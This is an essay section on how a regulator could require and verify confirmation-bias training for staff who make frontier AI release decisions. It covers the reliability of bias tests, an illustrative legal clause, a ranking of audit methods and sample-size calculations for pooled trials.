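Forensic units, airlines and nuclear plants avoid part of this problem by testing people on a task. An examiner has to match a print, a crew has to deal with a failing engine, and a reactor operator has to respond to an alarm. These tests are likely to expose people who learned nothing from the course. They work because someone knows the right answer, or at least what a competent person would do. The Dutch supervisors have no such answer for a board's decision, so they judge how the directors reach it.

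Passing a performance test doesn't show that the training taught the skill, or that the person will use it outside the test. Pilots, for example, may handle a simulated emergency well because they are experienced. Of the five cases, only the New York trial used random assignment to test whether the compulsory training changed what people did at work. Regulators usually make training compulsory for everyone at once, which leaves no untrained group for comparison.

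Changing procedures may again be more promising than trying to change people. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025), a systematic review, covers 38 studies of professionals, or people playing professional roles, in fields such as law, health care and education. Decision protocols, standard scoring guides and changes to how people received information consistently worked better than attempts to change attitudes or awareness. Successful measures typically limited people's discretion or prompted them at the moment of judgement. But most studies used simulated decisions, few followed people for long, and the review excluded research centred on confirmation bias.

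## How a regulator could write and verify a training requirement for AI

A regulator could require AI developers to train their staff against confirmation bias, but it would have trouble checking whether the training worked. Existing tests are too unreliable to show whether a particular person is biased, and a single company has too few decision-makers for the regulator to tell whether a course has helped them. The rule's drafters therefore need to decide early what the regulator will be able to check.

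### Choices in drafting the duty

A rule could define who must be trained by job title or by the decisions people make. Job titles are easier to check, but companies can change them, and a list of titles can leave out the people with the most power, as the American rule for nuclear plants leaves out senior executives. A rule based on decisions would cover anyone who designs or interprets the tests, writes or challenges the safety case, or votes on the release. It should also cover on-call staff, because in June 2026 OpenAI's responders had to judge whether a hacking test could continue.

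The trials give little reason to require many hours of training, since the business students and the risk analysts trained for less than two hours. Practice and feedback seem to matter more than length, and if a rule set only a number of hours, a company could meet it by showing a long lecture. Cases from trainees' own work are probably better than general puzzles, since the analysts' bias on everyday questions was only weakly related to their bias on questions about national risks.

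The clearest effect in the racing study came within a few days of training, which suggests holding it just before the release meeting. By then, however, the evaluators have chosen their tests, and the company may have announced a release date. Training evaluators before testing begins could influence which tests they choose. A developer could hold the main session before testing and add a short practice case before the meeting, though it would be guessing that the combination works. Annual refreshers would also be a guess, because most follow-up studies of training games stopped after eight to twelve weeks.

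A regulator's hardest choice is whether to prescribe a course or a result. A company can easily prove that it held a prescribed course, but the course may not work, and the rule may keep it in use after a better one appears. If the rule instead sets a result, such as "staff shall weigh evidence fairly", companies are free to find the best method, but the regulator needs a way to measure fairness. A compromise is to prescribe some training, require records of how staff handled contrary evidence, and use trials to decide which courses qualify.

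The following clause illustrates how these choices could fit together. It does not come from any law or published proposal.

1. A developer shall train everyone who designs or interprets safety tests for a major decision, writes or challenges the safety case, or takes part in the decision.
2. A major decision is a decision to release a frontier model, to start using it widely inside the company, or to continue or resume a test or service after a safety alert.
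3. Each person shall complete the training before working on the decision, and shall repeat it if more than three months pass before the decision.
4. The training shall include practice on realistic cases, with feedback on each person's answers. Once the regulator has approved a course on the strength of a controlled trial, the developer shall use an approved course.
5. Before testing begins, the developer shall record which results would count against going ahead. It shall then record what contrary evidence staff looked for, what they found and how they answered it.
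6. The developer shall keep these records and the underlying test logs for five years. The regulator shall choose which ones to inspect.
7. The regulator shall not license or penalise anyone on the basis of a score in a bias test.
8. Nothing in this clause shall delay a decision to stop or restrict a model.
9. This clause expires after five years unless an independent review finds that the training improves decisions.

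The fifth point would probably reduce bias more than the training, because it resembles asking students about the opposite result, which reduced their bias. Without the eighth, a company could claim that it had to train its staff before shutting something down.

### Six ways to check

The table ranks six verification methods from weakest to strongest. The ranking is a judgement about how close each method comes to the decisions that matter, and the costs are rough estimates.

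| Method | What it shows | Cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attendance records | Who was present | Almost nothing | Staff leave a video running while they work |
| 2. Knowledge test | Who can define and recognise the bias | Less than an hour per person | Staff share or memorise the answers |
| 3. Bias scale | How a group tends to test beliefs in short problems | About an hour per person | Staff practise the same kinds of problem |
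| 4. Simulated release decision with hidden contrary evidence | Whether people find and use the evidence when they know it is a test | Half a day per committee, plus specialists to write the cases | Staff search for the trick, or always vote to stop |
| 5. Unannounced case | Whether people do so without a reminder | As for a simulation, plus secrecy and safety precautions | Someone leaks the case |
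| 6. Audit of real decision files | Whether people looked for contrary evidence and answered it when the stakes were real | Several days of work by at least three specialists | Staff write the file for the auditor and keep their doubts out of it |

Knowledge tests rank low because knowing about confirmation bias has little to do with avoiding it. *The Assessment of Biases in Cognition* (Gertner, Zaromb and colleagues, 2016) describes a test built for IARPA, which also funded the detective game. The test measures both how well people recognise biases and how biased they are. Among 1,601 American adults, the correlation between recognising biases and avoiding confirmation bias was 0.04, which is practically zero. In Heerma van Voss and colleagues' study of risk analysts, nearly half of the analysts already knew about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students, but this knowledge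 had no significant effect on people's first scores.

### Why a bias test can't certify a person

The part of the IARPA test that measures confirmation bias has 12 items. In one, test-takers check the claim that a flu outbreak is more likely in a community with a shopping mall. They choose which facts to look up about eight cities, and those who look up almost only the cities with malls are scored as biased. In other items, test-takers make a provisional choice between two businesses and then decide what to read about them, or they choose questions for a job applicant.

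The test's internal consistency was low, between 0.49 and 0.57 depending on the version. When some of the participants took it again a month later, their two scores had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.62. These figures are partly the result of Gertner and colleagues' decision to measure all the habits that confirmation bias covers, which are only loosely related. They could have made the items more consistent by testing fewer habits or by making the purpose of the questions more obvious, but obvious questions would have measured what people know about bias rather than how biased they are.

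The scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 12. If the correlation between two attempts is 0.5, the typical error in one person's score is 12 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 8.5 points. Someone whose usual score is 50 would then score between 33 and 67 on 95% of attempts, a range that includes about five out of six test-takers.

Suppose a regulator let people work on release decisions only if they scored above the average on a test. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two tests a month apart is 0.5, a third of those who passed the first would fail the second, although they hadn't changed. A third of those who failed would pass, so a company could qualify many of its staff by letting them retake the test. Even with a correlation of 0.9, which is very high for a psychological test, about one in seven people would get a different result the second time.

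*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reviewed the available tests and found no reliable measure of confirmation bias based on how people perform rather than how they describe themselves. Berthet then built one from the interview task. For each of four personality traits, participants chose eight questions from a list of 20 to check whether someone had the trait. On average, 52% of the questions they chose presupposed the trait, compared with the 40% expected from random choice.

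The internal consistency of Berthet's test was 0.68, which he calls near-acceptable. But he gave it only once, to 102 first-year students, so the result doesn't show whether people's scores are stable. The test also covers only one habit, so it could miss an evaluator who asks balanced questions but dismisses an unwelcome answer. Combining many biases into one general score doesn't solve the problem. Berthet reports internal consistencies of only 0.23 to 0.48 for such scores. A later review of 108 studies, *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, concluded that some biases still lack reliable measures.

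Puzzles that have fooled people for decades are bad at measuring differences between them. Karvelis and Diaconescu, in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, explain that tasks which reliably produce an effect within a group tend to have low reliability when the same people retake them. If a puzzle misleads nearly everyone, people's scores differ little, and much of that difference is due to chance.

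Researchers can still use an unreliable test to compare groups, but the differences will look smaller. If the test's reliability is 0.5, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations will appear as about 0.35 (0.5 × √0.5), and researchers will need about twice as many people to detect it.

Tests given before and after a course also need an untrained group for comparison. Gertner and colleagues tested 38 employees of a testing company before and after a video, using a different version of the test each time. On confirmation bias, the 21 people who watched a video about cognitive biases improved by 6 points, while the 17 who watched a lecture about language improved by 8. The groups were small and neither change was statistically significant, but a company that tested only trained staff could easily credit the course for gains that came from practice with the test.

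A more reliable test might still measure the wrong thing. Gertner and colleagues propose comparing people's scores with their job performance, and using the test to identify what each person needs to practise. Using it to plan training would be much safer than using it to issue licences, because someone with a mistaken score would take an unnecessary lesson rather than lose her job.

### Simulations, unannounced cases and decision files

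In a simulated release decision, a committee might receive a 40-page file with a summary stating that the model failed every hacking task. An appendix would show that the testing software had cut off most attempts after two minutes. The case's writers would have included this flaw deliberately, so the right answer would be known. Observers would record whether anyone noticed the time limit, asked for longer runs or revised their estimate of the danger.

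Half of the cases should contain sound evidence that the model is safe enough. Otherwise a committee could pass by always voting to stop.

People look harder for contrary evidence when they know that someone has hidden it, so an unannounced case is more informative. Sellier and colleagues kept the purpose of their case secret from the students, but that would be harder at an AI company, where employees talk to each other and would notice a strange file.

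Unannounced cases could also be dangerous, because an engineer who knows that some alerts are tests may treat a real one as a test, much as the operator with two hundred false alarms stops opening them. A regulator should therefore use routine work, such as a request to review an old evaluation, rather than fake emergencies. Staff should agree in advance that some requests will be tests, and a senior person who knows about the test should be able to stop it before anyone acts on the result.

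Audits of decision files examine real decisions, but auditors first have to agree on what good reasoning looks like. US intelligence agencies offer a precedent. Congress demanded standards for analysts' reasoning after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. These standards now include describing uncertainty properly and considering alternatives, and a government office checks reports against them.

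*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can apply these standards consistently. Fifteen raters, who all held or were studying for research degrees in the humanities, spent two hours practising and agreeing on how to interpret the criteria. They then scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

| Raters whose scores are averaged | Agreement (0 to 1) |
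|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Marcoci and colleagues consider a single rater's reliability poor and recommend at least three raters per report. They also found that dropping one of the eight criteria, on the use of visual information, raised the agreement among three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. An AI regulator might similarly do better with a few questions that have fairly clear answers, such as "Did staff run a test that could have shown that the model was dangerous?"

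Experienced auditors might agree more often than these raters did, but real release files are longer and harder to judge. The raters got through about 16 short reports a day. If three auditors each spent two days on a release file, the review would take six working days in total, which a regulator could manage for the few major decisions a developer makes each year. Even auditors who agree could be wrong, because all three might overlook the same weak test.

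A file can also look balanced because staff recorded a few easy objections and left out the serious one. Auditors should therefore compare the file with the raw test logs and talk to people who disagreed with the decision. They should also check when staff wrote down which results would count against going ahead, because a list written after the tests is much weaker evidence of an open mind.

### How many people a trial needs

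To show that the training caused good performance, a regulator would also need a comparison with untrained people. In the racing study, 72.2% of untrained students made the wrong choice, compared with 58.8% of trained students. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

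Here p₁ is 0.722, p₂ is 0.588, and p is their average, 0.655. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The top of the fraction is about 3.53 and the bottom is 0.134², or about 0.018, so each group needs about 196 people. A slightly simpler formula gives 194.

A release committee of ten is, for practical purposes, too small to ever show that its training worked. It could train five members and leave the other five untrained. If the training worked as well as it seems to have worked for the students, on average 3.6 of the untrained members and 2.9 of the trained ones would make the wrong choice, and the committee would have only about a 2% chance of a statistically significant result. Giving each member many cases would help, but members would stop being surprised by them after the first few.

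A regulator would therefore have to organise trials across several companies. Twelve companies could reach the total of 392 by contributing about 33 people each. Each company would randomly assign half of its participants to training in January and the other half to training in July. In April, everyone would review the same unannounced case. As in the New York police trial, everyone would eventually get the training. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the racing study, in which students chose their own dates. Testing people about three months after the January training would show whether the effect lasts.

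Trained staff might tell untrained colleagues what they had learned, which would make the training look less effective. Researchers could prevent this by training whole companies at different times. But colleagues tend to think alike, so 20 people from one company provide less information than 20 people from different companies. If 5% of the variation in answers came from differences between companies, a simple comparison of trained and untrained companies would need nearly 40 companies, with 20 people from each. METR's comparison of safety policies covered only twelve companies. The regulator could add banks, hospitals and public bodies that decide whether to use AI systems, but it would then learn less about the developers of the most advanced models.

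Once a course had passed such a trial, attendance records would become more useful, because the regulator would know roughly how much attending helped. A company would only have to show that it gave the same course to people similar to those in the trial. The regulator could require companies to take part in a trial before it required training from everyone.

Mandel and Tetlock have made a similar proposal for intelligence agencies. According to the editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, they argue that agencies could substantially improve their methods for correcting analysts' judgement by testing those methods scientifically. Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest that structured techniques could add to the benefits of training. A pooled trial could also test this by giving some of the trained staff a form with the question about the opposite result.

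### Objections to compulsory training

Critics could reasonably object that a legal duty to train staff would lead to box-ticking, with companies buying the cheapest course that complied and staff clicking through it. The course would take little staff time. If 50 people took a 90-minute course four times a year, they would spend 300 hours on it, about a sixth of one employee's working year. It would be worse if a company cited its course to deflect requests for outside reviewers or better tests. Inspecting decision files makes box-ticking harder, but companies can also learn to produce convincing files.

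Training could also give people false assurance. In Gertner and colleagues' experiment, people who watched a video about biases got much better at recognising them and became more confident in how well they had done on the test, but they were no less biased than people who watched a lecture about language. A release committee that was similarly confident and biased might be harder to argue with than an untrained one. In the racing study, however, students trained with the game were less confident in their decisions, so the danger may depend on the kind of training. A regulator could reduce it by forbidding developers to cite a training certificate as evidence in a safety case.

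A more fundamental objection is that much of the bias may come from incentives, and a course doesn't change what an executive gains from a launch. It might even help her defend the launch by teaching her to find flaws in tests she dislikes. No trial has shown whether the students' improvement would persist if they were offered a large bonus for racing. The pooled trial could examine this by recording whose pay depends on a launch and comparing their improvement with other participants'. Whatever the result, a regulator could act on incentives directly, for example with a rule on bonuses like the one in the forensic code.

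Regulators can be biased too. Officials who have made a course compulsory will want to believe it works, and may accept a favourable trial more readily than an unfavourable one. Independent researchers should therefore run the trials. The expiry date in the illustrative clause is also meant to counter this bias, since the regulator's supporters must produce evidence if they want to keep the rule.

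Inspectors also have expectations about the companies they inspect. If they know that a model later caused harm, they may find carelessness in a file they would otherwise have approved. The regulator could remove the company's name from the file and have raters score it before they learn what happened after the release. It could also measure the effect of knowing the outcome by giving the same file to two groups of raters and telling only one group that the release ended badly. If the groups gave very different scores, the regulator would have to correct its scoring procedure before penalising any company.
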